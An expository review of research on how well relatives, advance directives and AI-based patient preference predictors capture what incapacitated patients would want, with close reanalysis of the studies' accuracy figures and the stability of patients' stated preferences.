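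People's predictions for their partner were close to their own choices, which is consistent with projection. When they had to decide for the partner, however, they knowingly chose more treatment than they expected the partner to want. They accepted treatment at a chance of success about 5 percentage points lower than they thought the partner would, and about 7 points lower than they would for themselves. Most accuracy studies only ask for a prediction, so they miss this gap. Interviews in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggest that surrogates weren't deliberately defying their partner, because they believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

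The Swiss families also leaned towards treatment. Frey and colleagues used signal detection analysis, which separately measures how well a predictor distinguishes people who want treatment from people who don't, and how readily the predictor answers "treat" when in doubt. The relatives distinguished between them better than chance, but when in doubt they tended to predict that the patient wanted treatment. This helps explain why they were so much more accurate in scenarios where most patients wanted it.

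Surrogates and doctors don't always err towards too much treatment. Clayton and colleagues describe a small study in which, among families that had done little planning, White surrogates tended to choose too much treatment and Black surrogates too little. In a study of 258 older outpatients, primary care doctors significantly underestimated how many would want resuscitation after a stroke.

### Does it help to read the directive or talk about it?

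The best test of whether documents make relatives' predictions more accurate is a randomised trial by Ditto and colleagues (2001), *Advance directives as acts of communication*. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate the patient had chosen. Of the surrogates, 62% were the patient's spouse and 29% were the patient's child. Each surrogate made 36 predictions about whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine illness scenarios.

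The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, surrogates predicted without seeing a directive. In the other four, the patient filled in a directive and the surrogate read it before predicting. Two of these groups used a scenario-based directive, which records what the patient wants in particular situations, and two used a value-based one. For each type of directive, one group discussed it and the other did not, so the researchers could test the type of document and the conversation separately.

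None of the four groups was significantly more accurate, in any scenario or for any treatment, than the control surrogates, who had read nothing. This includes the surrogates who had read concrete answers and discussed them with the patient.

The trial could have missed a gain of a few percentage points in overall accuracy, but probably not one of ten. In a study of 249 couples that Clayton and colleagues summarise, individual spouses' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the standard deviation was similar in the trial, which had about 80 pairs in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 16 × √(2/80), or about 2.5 points.

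The conversations did change how people felt. Among pairs in which the patient had never completed a directive, discussion improved how well the surrogate seemed to understand the patient's wishes and how comfortable the pair felt. That comfort has some value, since deciding for a dying relative is distressing. But a surrogate who feels more certain without being more accurate may be less inclined to ask for help or question a first impression. Batteux and colleagues similarly found that people who had discussed the subject with their partner felt they knew more, and that those who felt they knew more were more confident. But they were no more likely to make the decision they predicted their partner would make.

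Other trials of discussion have been small, and none is a clear success. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes one in which surrogates of 30 older women joined a discussion of the woman's values and then predicted her choices in 30 situations. Their agreement was significantly higher than a control group's in three of the 30 situations, and one or two such differences would be expected by chance. Clayton and colleagues count the same trial as evidence that listening to such discussions helps, which seems to overstate the result.

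Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, tried a longer conversation at a Portuguese palliative care service. A doctor spent 40 to 50 minutes with the patient and caregiver, going through the patient's directive or, in the control group, reviewing the patient's symptoms. A month later, the caregivers filled in the directive again as they thought best for the patient.

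After the discussion, agreement improved on 8 of the 12 questions, compared with 3 in the control group. Agreement on CPR rose from 72% to 83%, but fell from 66% to 62% in the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 29 pairs in each group, a worthwhile improvement could easily have failed to reach significance. A doctor's explanations might still help, even though reading and talking at home do not.

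### Who predicts better

Conversation looks more helpful in studies that simply compare surrogates with one another. Clayton and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Sulmasy and colleagues of 300 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which average accuracy was 66%. Surrogates who had talked in detail with the patient about the end of life had 1.89 times the odds of predicting correctly. If surrogates who hadn't were right 60% of the time, those who had would be right about 74% of the time.

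That would be a substantial gain if the conversation caused it. But families who talk about death in detail probably differ in other ways from families who don't, and may have understood each other better to begin with. They may also have talked many times over the years. The randomised trials are better evidence about a single organised discussion, but they can't rule out a benefit from a long habit of talking.

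The same study found higher accuracy when the patient or surrogate had finished high school, and when the surrogate did not attend a church or temple. Surrogates with personal experience of life-sustaining treatment had 0.41 times the odds of predicting correctly, which would lower an accuracy of 60% to 38%. They may have been remembering another patient's treatment instead of thinking about this patient's wishes, but the study can't establish the reason.

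Accuracy also depends somewhat on the relationship. In the study of 249 couples, wives averaged 74% accuracy and husbands 69%. Other research in the same review found that spouses were more accurate than adult children, and that families with little conflict were more accurate than those with a lot.

In the Swiss study, asking several relatives was little more accurate than asking one. A relative picked at random would have been 67% accurate, the surrogate the patient would have chosen was 68% accurate, and the relative the law would appoint was 70% accurate. Families who discussed each case and agreed on an answer reached 71%, and a majority vote of the relatives' separate predictions reached 72%. None of these differences was reliable.

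Voting works best when people make different mistakes. If three relatives were each right 67% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right with probability

0.67³ + 3 × 0.67² × 0.33 ≈ 0.75

The families fell short of this, probably because relatives share memories and assumptions and so tend to make the same mistakes. The vote also benefited from the way Frey and colleagues handled ties, which occurred in 17% of cases. They counted a tie as a refusal of treatment, to offset the relatives' lean toward accepting it. When they counted ties as acceptance instead, accuracy dropped to 64%. Groups did have one advantage in the scenarios that divided patients, where only discussion and voting predicted better than chance who wanted treatment.

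### Why didn't the directives help?

Ditto and colleagues' trial may have found no benefit because the documents didn't contain the information the surrogates needed. This explanation fits the value-based directive well, since general values are a weak guide to particular treatments. A scenario-based directive should be more useful, but answers about one state of health often don't carry over to another.

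Surrogates may also lack information about the illness, which a record of the patient's values would not supply. Clayton and colleagues describe a tiny experiment with 14 pairs of patients and surrogates. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted which of three kinds of care their relative would want, compared with a third of those who heard a verbal description.

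Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because directives helped some readers. Coppola and colleagues gave the two types of directive to 24 primary care doctors, who were predicting for their own patients, and to 17 hospital doctors, who had never met the patients. The study used four treatments and nine scenarios, as in the trial with relatives. The scenario-based directive made the hospital doctors significantly more accurate, but only in some scenarios. Neither directive made the primary care doctors more accurate.

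A directive probably contains mostly things that people close to the patient already know or believe, so a stranger can learn more from it. An AI agent that has just started working for someone is in the position of the hospital doctor. The failure of directives to help relatives is therefore weak evidence that a written record wouldn't help an agent. If anything, the comparison favours giving the agent the person's answers about concrete cases, because the hospital doctors' clear gains came from that type of directive. But there were only 17 of these doctors, and they had the most room to improve because they started with the lowest accuracy of any group.

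There is also evidence that readers don't always use what they read. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia*, asked 1,445 American adults what a husband or wife should choose for an unconscious 85-year-old. In some versions, the patient had left a directive that clearly asked for either life-extending treatment or comfort care in exactly this situation, so respondents could follow it without having to infer what the patient wanted.

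| Patient's condition | Directive asked for | Share who went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Comfort care | 9% |
| Dementia | Life-extending treatment | 27.5% |
| Physical disability only | Comfort care | 23% |
| Physical disability only | Life-extending treatment | 8% |

Most people followed the directive. About a quarter of respondents recommended life-extending treatment for a patient with dementia who had no directive, compared with 72.5% when the patient had asked for it. But respondents were most willing to overrule patients whose wishes differed from what they thought sensible. Many evidently felt that life with a physical disability was worth prolonging by invasive means, but that life with dementia wasn't.

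These respondents were deciding for an imaginary stranger, and someone deciding for a spouse of forty years might follow the instructions more closely or less. We can't tell from the study how many of the errors in Ditto and colleagues' trial came from surrogates who read the directive and disagreed with it. The study does show that a clear document doesn't guarantee that the person deciding will follow it.

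When the patient had been unsure, respondents tended to recommend whatever they would want for themselves. Nicholas and colleagues therefore advise people to choose a surrogate whose preferences resemble their own. The advice fits the research on projection, since a surrogate who assumes the patient shares their preferences will usually be right if the patient has chosen someone with similar preferences.

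## Do people keep the preferences they state?

Researchers score a relative's prediction against an answer the patient gave once. If the patient would have answered differently a month later, the relative may have understood her well and still been marked wrong. Advance directives depend even more on answers lasting, since doctors may read them years after the patient signed them. To test whether answers last, researchers have asked the same people the same questions again, days to years later.

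### How often answers change

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed people's preferences over time. Only 24 had enough data to measure stability, and in 17 of those, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same.

Seventeen out of 24 is 71%, but this is the share of studies, not of patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* mistakenly cites the review for the claim that approximately 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably. Auriemma and colleagues thought the studies differed too much in their methods, intervals and definitions of stability to yield a single estimate.

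A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. These rates are high partly because the reviewers counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, and used the highest figure when a study reported several.

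*The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) followed 104 American patients whose cancer had progressed despite chemotherapy and whose oncologists expected them to live six months or less. Interviewers asked each patient to choose between treatment that extended life as much as possible, even with more pain, and care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if it shortened life. They repeated the question a month later and, where they could, after two and three months.

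After a month, 84 patients (81%) gave the same answer. At the start, 55 had chosen longer life and 49 comfort, so about half would have matched by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is 0.61. Over the whole follow-up, 71 patients (68%) never changed their answer. The true figure is probably lower, because only 44 patients answered all four times, and those who dropped out counted as stable if they hadn't changed by then.

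The changes had no consistent direction. In the first month, 11 patients moved towards comfort and 9 towards longer life, so the group's overall preferences barely changed although a fifth of its members had switched. One patient switched every month, first to longer life, then back to comfort, then to longer life again.

A changed answer may mean that the person now wants something different. It may also be a slip, or the person may have had no view until the question prompted one.

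### Change that comes with illness

Someone who has never been on a ventilator can only imagine it. After a week on one, she may dread it more than before or find she could bear it again.

*Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness* (Fried, Van Ness and colleagues, 2007) followed 226 people for two years. All were aged 60 or over and had cancer, heart failure or lung disease. Participants imagined a flare-up of their illness that would kill them without treatment. They said whether they would accept a burdensome treatment at various risks of dying anyway, and an easier treatment at various risks of severe disability.

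Over time, people became slightly less willing to go through burdensome treatment or to risk severe cognitive disability. People with greater disability, a poorer quality of life or a shorter life expectancy were less willing. Random errors in people's answers would not vary with their health in this way, so at least part of the shift was probably real. But the shift was small, and people still differed substantially at the end, so a doctor who assumed that every patient gradually comes to prefer comfort would be wrong about many of them.

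*Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* describes moves from aggressive treatment towards comfort as far more common than the reverse. The 11 to 9 split among the cancer patients doesn't support that, although 20 changes in one month are weak evidence about a slow drift. In the studies Murali and colleagues reviewed, the direction seemed to depend on the patient's circumstances. Hopelessness was associated with a shift towards quality of life in one trial, and misunderstanding the prognosis was associated with a shift towards aggressive treatment in another.

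People also revise their views about which conditions are worse than death. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* is an American government summary of a study by Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues. Between a quarter and a third of those who first rated a severe state, such as coma or chronic uncontrolled pain, as worse than death later rated it better than death. The son of the woman with pneumonia needs to know which outcomes his mother would find unacceptable, and her earlier answers may no longer hold.

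Researchers know less about what causes preferences to change. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, mapped 40 studies, most of which tracked preferences about particular treatments. Only eight measured preferences before and after an event. Four of these looked at treatment for depression, two at entering a hospice, one at a hospital admission and one at new financial constraints. Just two of the studies set out to recruit people over 80. Robinson and colleagues note that people often misremember what they used to want, so a doctor can't reliably find out by asking the patient whether a preference has changed.

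### Answers that vary from day to day

People contradict themselves even within days, when their circumstances can hardly have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as their number of dependent children and the years of life they stood to gain. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

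On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. An agent that learns from a person's hardest decisions therefore learns from the least reliable ones.

Some participants seemed to simplify their method as the sessions went on, relying on fewer features. Others varied without a clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that it is hard to tell the two apart from choices alone. These participants were deciding about strangers in a survey, so the rates may differ for patients deciding about themselves.

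### Answers that the form supplies

People who have never thought about feeding tubes may form a preference only while filling out an advance directive, and the form's design may then affect what they choose. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested this with real directives in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*. They randomly assigned 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases to one of three versions of a form. One had comfort already marked as the goal and life-sustaining treatments already refused. Another had longer life marked and the treatments accepted, and the third was blank. Patients could cross out any marked choice and pick another.

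Among patients who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort when it was the default, 61% when there was no default and 43% when longer life was the default. Choices about particular treatments also varied with the default. With the comfort default, 54% refused a feeding tube, compared with 26% with the life-extending default. The difference for ventilators was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance.

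An investigator then telephoned the patients, explained the experiment and offered them the chance to change their answers. Only 2 of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care. Their figures support this for about a third of the patients. Assuming a default never pushes anyone away from the option it favours, 43% would have chosen comfort on every form, 23% would not have chosen it on any form, and the other 34% would have chosen whichever option the form had marked. These estimates are rough because the groups were small and 37 patients never returned a form.

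An answer supplied by a form can look stable. A patient who accepts the option already marked on a form, and is content with it when someone explains the experiment, may well give the same answer next month. Repeating the question word for word can expose slips and changes of mind, but to find out whether the form supplied the answer, a doctor has to ask differently, for example by reversing the order of the options. An AI agent that proposes the cheapest flight and treats silence as consent can't tell whether the traveller prefers that flight or had no view.

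### The limit on any predictor

Instability limits how accurate any predictor can appear, whether it is a daughter or a language model. Suppose a patient has a fixed preference for or against a treatment, but each time she answers there is a probability e that she gives the wrong answer, independently of the other times. Two of her answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

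The 71% from the 2014 review is not a true estimate of stability, but it is a plausible value to try. Setting the agreement to 0.71 and solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2 × 0.71 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.18

A perfect prediction of a patient's preference would match any single answer she gives only about 82% of the time, because she would misstate that preference the other 18% of the time.

If the 29% of changed answers are instead real changes of mind, the old answers were correct when people gave them, but a predictor that reproduces them will match what people want now only 71% of the time. To do better, it would have to work out who had changed their mind. The table gives both limits for three levels of agreement. Agreement among the cancer patients was 81% after a month. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Granada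 kept their preferences for 18 months.

| Agreement between two answers | Best possible score if changes are slips | Score of a predictor tied to old answers if changes are real |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 82% | 71% |
| 81% | 89% | 81% |
| 86% | 92% | 86% |

Some of the errors that researchers attribute to relatives may therefore be the patients' own. If a relative reads the underlying preference correctly with probability a, the relative's score against single answers is:

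score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With the relatives' average score of 0.68 and e = 0.18, their real accuracy, a, is about 0.78. This assumes that the patients in those studies were as inconsistent as the 71% figure implies. If the patients were more consistent, the relatives' real accuracy was closer to 0.68.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* concedes that surrogates may already have reached the upper limit of accuracy, and argues that the only way to find out is to build a predictor and compare its accuracy with theirs. On these figures, a predictor could still improve on 68% but is unlikely to get far beyond 82%.

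In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people answer survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. When their 1,052 American participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. A language model given each person's two-hour interview and other survey answers was right 72.8% of the time, about two-thirds of the way from 59.3% to 79.5%.

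The repeat rate is a useful benchmark, but a predictor could score above it if people's inconsistencies are slips. A slip in either of a person's two answers can lower the repeat rate, while a perfect predictor loses points only for slips in the one answer it is scored against. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect predictor could reach about 88% when the repeat rate is 79.5%.

### Slips or changes of mind?

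If a patient's answers vary because of slips, a doctor should ask several times and go with the commonest answer. With e = 0.18, the majority of three answers would be wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.09

This halves the error, but only if the slips are independent. Asking three times in one afternoon would mostly test the patient's memory.

If a patient has changed her mind, combining her old and new answers gives a less accurate picture of what she wants now, because the old answers can outweigh the latest one. The doctor should then rely on the latest answer and ask again after anything likely to change it, such as a hospital stay, news of a worse prognosis or treatment for depression.

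Comparing answers given at short and long intervals is one way to tell the two explanations apart. If patients contradict themselves only by mistake, they should do so as often after a week as after a year, but if their preferences change, agreement should fall as the gap grows. Lockhart and colleagues found that judgements about states worse than death became less stable with longer gaps. Keswani and colleagues also found that people's decision patterns matched less well the further apart the sessions were.

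The studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed point the other way. Among the 15 good-quality ones, longer follow-up was not associated with more change, but each additional interview was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their preferences. Slips would produce this pattern, because each interview is another chance to make one. If e is 0.1, 18% of people with fixed preferences would contradict themselves at least once in two interviews, 27% in three and 34% in four. But more interviews would also catch more temporary changes of mind, and 15 very different studies can't settle the question.

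Slips alone could also explain why the cancer patients' answers changed. Agreement of 81% after a month implies that e is about 0.11. Given how many patients answered two, three or four times, slips would cause about 31 of the 104 to change their answer at least once, and 33 did. But if 19% had really changed their minds each month, about 37 would have changed their answer, and the study was too small to distinguish 31 from 37.

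Since both explanations probably apply, it makes sense to ask about important decisions twice, some days apart, and again after a major change in health. Murali and colleagues go further and, like Sudore and Fried, want planning to prepare people to make decisions as they arise. That helps most when the patient can still take part. The woman with pneumonia can't, so her son has to rely on what she said earlier.

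### Whose preferences last

In the 2014 review, hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable preferences than older people without serious illnesses. Preferences were also more stable among better-educated people and people who had done advance care planning. Changes in health had no consistent effect on stability across the nine studies that examined them. Murali and colleagues found no link between stability and age or gender in any study that tested for one.

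People whose views are already settled may be more inclined to plan, so the finding about planning may not mean that planning settles people's views. Randomised trials are a better test, and three of those that Murali and colleagues reviewed found that planning programmes made no significant difference to how stable people's preferences were.

Auriemma and colleagues also found that preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. In a national American study described by Physician's Weekly, most older people who said in 2012 that they would reject life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain still said so in 2018, with agreement of 92% for disability and 86% for pain. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that only 700 of 5,646 older Americans (12%)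 changed whether their living will limited treatment over eight years, although people can change their minds without rewriting a living will.

Refusals may look steadier than they are simply because they are common. Suppose 80% of people would really refuse a treatment, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Among those who refuse when first asked, 88% will refuse again. Among those who accept, only 65% will accept again, because many of them would really refuse and accepted by mistake. The rarer answer contains a larger share of mistakes, so it is worth asking again when someone gives an unusual answer, such as a fit person who says she would refuse a ventilator even for a few days.

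Patients who understand their illness less well may also be more likely to change their preferences. In the cancer study, 14 of the 48 patients who did not describe themselves as terminally ill changed their preference within a month, compared with 6 of the 48 who did. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was the only significant one among about ten characteristics.

Stability also depends on what the question is about. Schneiderman's patients kept their general instructions for a year, but Murali and colleagues found no sign that broad goals are steadier than specific wishes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people in Britain for 24 weeks and asked how important six goals were to them. At least 80% gave stable ratings to goals such as comfort and independence, which most considered important throughout. Only 61% gave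 stable ratings to extending life, one of the few values linked to wanting CPR in Heyland's study of Canadian hospitals.

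## Can a computer model predict a patient's choices better than a relative can?

Relatives predict patients' choices with about 68% accuracy, and patients' own inconsistency probably stops any predictor from getting far above 82%. A computer model could therefore do noticeably better than a relative without being close to perfect. Researchers have proposed two main kinds of model. A patient preference predictor (PPP) relies on data about similar people, while a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) relies on the patient's own words, answers or records.

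### Predicting from people like the patient

The simplest predictor uses no information about the patient except the prognosis. KevinMD's *Interesting study from New Scientist* (2007), a short blog post, reports an early version. Most people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and most refuse it if the chance is lower. By this rule, the woman with pneumonia would accept the ventilator regardless of her remark about machines, because her doctors think she will probably recover.

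*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a fuller proposal by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. They would then calculate how the answers vary with those facts. When a patient loses the capacity to decide, a doctor would enter her medical situation and the same facts about her into a program, which would output what people like her usually want.

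Suppose that a third of people are over 80, and that 40% of them want a certain treatment, compared with 75% of younger people. Overall, 63% want it, so predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 63% of the time. A PPP that used age would predict "no" for people over 80 and "yes" for the rest, with an accuracy of

(1/3 × 0.60) + (2/3 × 0.75) = 0.70

Age adds about 7 percentage points in this invented example. But the PPP is wrong about every person over 80 who wants the treatment, because it makes the same prediction for everyone with the same characteristics. Adding more characteristics makes the groups smaller, but the PPP still can't distinguish two people who match on all of them.

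### Predicting from the patient's own material

The P4 is meant to overcome that limit. The 2024 proposal opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether to continue tube feeding. A PPP might show that most young women with her background would refuse tube feeding, while a P4 might identify evidence in her own writing that she would want it to continue.

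Developers would build a P4 by fine-tuning a language model on material by or about one person, ideally with permission she gave in advance. The material could include emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. She could also answer questions about imagined treatments or take part in discrete choice experiments, perhaps as a game on her phone. If she had already lost capacity, people close to her could answer questions about what she would want. Developers could give medical material more influence than, say, her shopping history by repeating it more often during training.

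A surrogate or doctor would then ask the model about the treatment in question. The model would predict S's choice and, ideally, how certain she would be and how much she would want her family involved.

According to the proposal, a P4 would work for people whose wishes are unusual for their group, and in situations that no survey covered. But the suggestion that S wouldn't need to resemble other people at all goes too far. If her emails never mention tube feeding, the model can only infer her wishes from what people who write such emails tend to want, and it learned that from other people's text. One version of the proposal starts with a model trained on population data and then fine-tunes it on the individual. That seems more promising, because the model would have relevant data to use where S's own material is limited.

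Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, were still developing a detailed prototype in early 2026 and had not formally tested one. Other groups have tested parts of the idea.

### A predictor trained on Swiss survey answers

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, summarises the first working patient preference predictor (PPP) based on machine learning. Starke and colleagues built it with answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want CPR. One used demographic data, another used data a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences.

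The researchers tested the models by fivefold cross-validation. They split the sample into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. Every prediction was therefore about someone whose answer wasn't in the model's training data. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, with average accuracy of up to 70.6%.

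How good that is depends on the base rate. In Meier and colleagues' study of beliefs about CPR, which drew on the same survey programme, 65.2% of participants wanted to be resuscitated. The share was probably similar in Starke and colleagues' study, though the samples weren't identical. If so, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model improved on that by about 5 points, or roughly 100 of the 1,811 people.

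This also limits how much the personal data can have helped. A reasonable demographic model should do no worse than a rule that always predicts "yes", so the personal data probably added no more than about 5 points. That is a small gain for a project based on the premise that personal information substantially improves predictions. However, a general survey on ageing may not contain the most useful personal information, and a patient's answers to specific medical dilemmas might add more.

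The models did predict better than partners, but some of their lead may have come from knowing the base rate. Partners who knew only that two-thirds of older people want CPR could have scored about 65% by always guessing yes. Doctors would gain most from a model that could identify the third who don't want CPR, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that ability.

The models were also trained on poorly informed answers, since few older Swiss adults know how rarely CPR succeeds. Even perfect predictions of those answers would reflect this misunderstanding as well as people's preferences.

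### A prototype that learns from dilemmas

In August 2026 Thiha and colleagues reported a test of a P4 prototype that learns from dilemmas the user works through. In 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, the model predicted the patients' choices with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the surrogates. Surrogates who saw the model's output reached 61.7%.

The model's 81.7% is probably close to the highest score possible given patients' inconsistency, but the test was very small. The percentages would fit 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, or five answers for each pair. If the 60 answers were independent, the margin of error on the model's score would be about 10 points either way. The true margin is wider because several answers came from the same person, so one patient with unusual views could shift the result noticeably. Even so, a lead of about 27 points over the surrogates is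 unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The model led by as much as it did partly because the surrogates did badly. It would have led by 14 points against relatives who were right 68% of the time, the average in earlier research. The surrogates may have known the patients unusually poorly, or the dilemmas may have been unusually hard. Relatives predict worst in scenarios that divide patients, as a good dilemma should. If the dilemmas were unusually hard, that would help explain the surrogates' low score and make the model's score more impressive.

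The model also had better information, since it had learned from the patient's own answers to dilemmas, while the surrogates presumably had to rely on memory. Thiha and colleagues found that cases and free text raised the model's accuracy by 15 points compared with ratings of values alone. That implies ratings alone gave about 67% accuracy, roughly what an average relative achieves. This fits the earlier evidence that ratings of general values predict treatment choices poorly and that answers about concrete cases predict them better.

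### Why did surrogates gain so little from the model?

If the surrogates had simply copied the model, they would have scored 81.7%. Suppose instead that they switched to its answer in a fixed share of the cases where they disagreed with it, whether or not it was right. Their gain would then be that share of the gap between them:

share = (61.7 − 55.0) / (81.7 − 55.0) = 0.25

They would have deferred to the model in only about a quarter of the disagreements. The improvement amounted to about four answers in 60, so it could be chance, and the real figure may be higher or lower.

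Relatives have understandable reasons to keep their first answer. A son who is confident he knows what his mother would want has little reason to trust a program over his own experience of her. Batteux and colleagues found that surrogates may also knowingly choose something other than what they think the patient would want. A better prediction won't change that. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors: Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used* is a study of how surrogates view such tools.

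Surrogates might be more willing to change their minds if they saw the evidence behind a prediction. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a Singaporean system that learns a person's priorities from scenarios, then shows which values led to each recommendation and where those values conflict. A daughter who read that her father had twice refused treatment that would leave him bedbound could check this against what she remembered. But directives didn't make relatives more accurate in Ditto and colleagues' trial, so researchers would need to test whether showing the evidence helps.

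### What 86.7% agreement means

NUS Medicine reports that an early prototype had 86.7% agreement with its users. That figure comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), and it does not measure how often the system predicted people's choices.

Sim and colleagues held workshops where 15 people aged 40 or over each trained an AI agent, based on the language model GPT-4o, to act as their healthcare proxy. Six of them couldn't name anyone they trusted in that role. Participants chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to a terminal illness with weeks to live, and decided whether they wanted CPR in each.

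After each decision by a participant, the agent displayed its recommendation and reasons. The participant said whether they agreed and could give feedback, which went into the prompt for the next scenario. Participants said they agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), including nine that were the opposite of what they had just chosen. Only 56 recommendations (74.7%) matched the participants' own choices.

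Even 74.7% is only slightly above the base rate. Twelve of the 15 participants wanted CPR for the treatable infection, and 12 refused it when they had only weeks to live. Choosing the most common answer in every scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, or 70.7%. The agent's personal information therefore produced three more matches than a rule that ignored the individual, although that rule benefits from hindsight about which answers were most common.

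Training didn't clearly improve the agent either. It matched 12 of the 15 participants in the first scenario and 12 in the last. It did worst in the middle scenario, about a patient left bedbound by chemotherapy, where it matched eight. The scenarios differed in difficulty. The agent also received only the most recent round of feedback, so a system with a longer memory might learn more.

When the agent and the participant disagreed, the participant adopted the agent's view in 9 of 19 cases. The agent may have reminded people of something they cared about, which would make it useful for planning. It may also have swayed their answers, as the pre-marked forms seem to have done in Halpern and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can't tell persuasion from good prediction if they measure agreement only after people have seen the recommendation. They need to record each person's choice first, as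 Sim and colleagues did, and score the system against it.

### Do language models act on stated values?

A person who hasn't worked through any dilemmas can still tell a language model what matters to them. Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, using 50 simulated patients who had lost capacity and needed an urgent decision. For each patient, they wrote five profiles of the patient's values, in formats including numerical rankings, questionnaires answered in words and short narratives. Language models identified the treatment under consideration in 44 of the 50 cases, then recommended whether to give it.

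Three experts scored the recommendations out of 5. The average was 3.92 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Scores were highest with the short narratives, which agrees with Thiha and colleagues' finding that free text is worth collecting. But no actual patient said what they would have chosen. The experts could judge only whether a recommendation seemed to fit the profile, and opposite choices can fit the same values.

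Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, measured how much a stated value changes a model's advice. The study used four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and two cases, a cancer patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each model gave a recommendation with no stated preference, then again after each of 12 statements, for example that the patient put quality of life ahead of length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5. Sensitivity is the change in that rating as a share of the largest possible change:

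sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

Average sensitivity ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points on the scale. (Basu also describes this as 3% to 7% of the possible shift, but the formula gives 13% to 27%.) DeepSeek-R1's rating always moved in the direction the patient's statement implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

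A small shift may be appropriate. Someone with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever they think about quality of life, and a model that already recommends cautious treatment has little room to become more cautious. With only two cases and ratings that the models assigned themselves, the exact figures don't mean much.

The differences between the models are more troubling. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point difference is larger than the average effect of a stated value on any of the four models, so the advice a patient gets could depend more on which model the hospital bought than on what the patient said.

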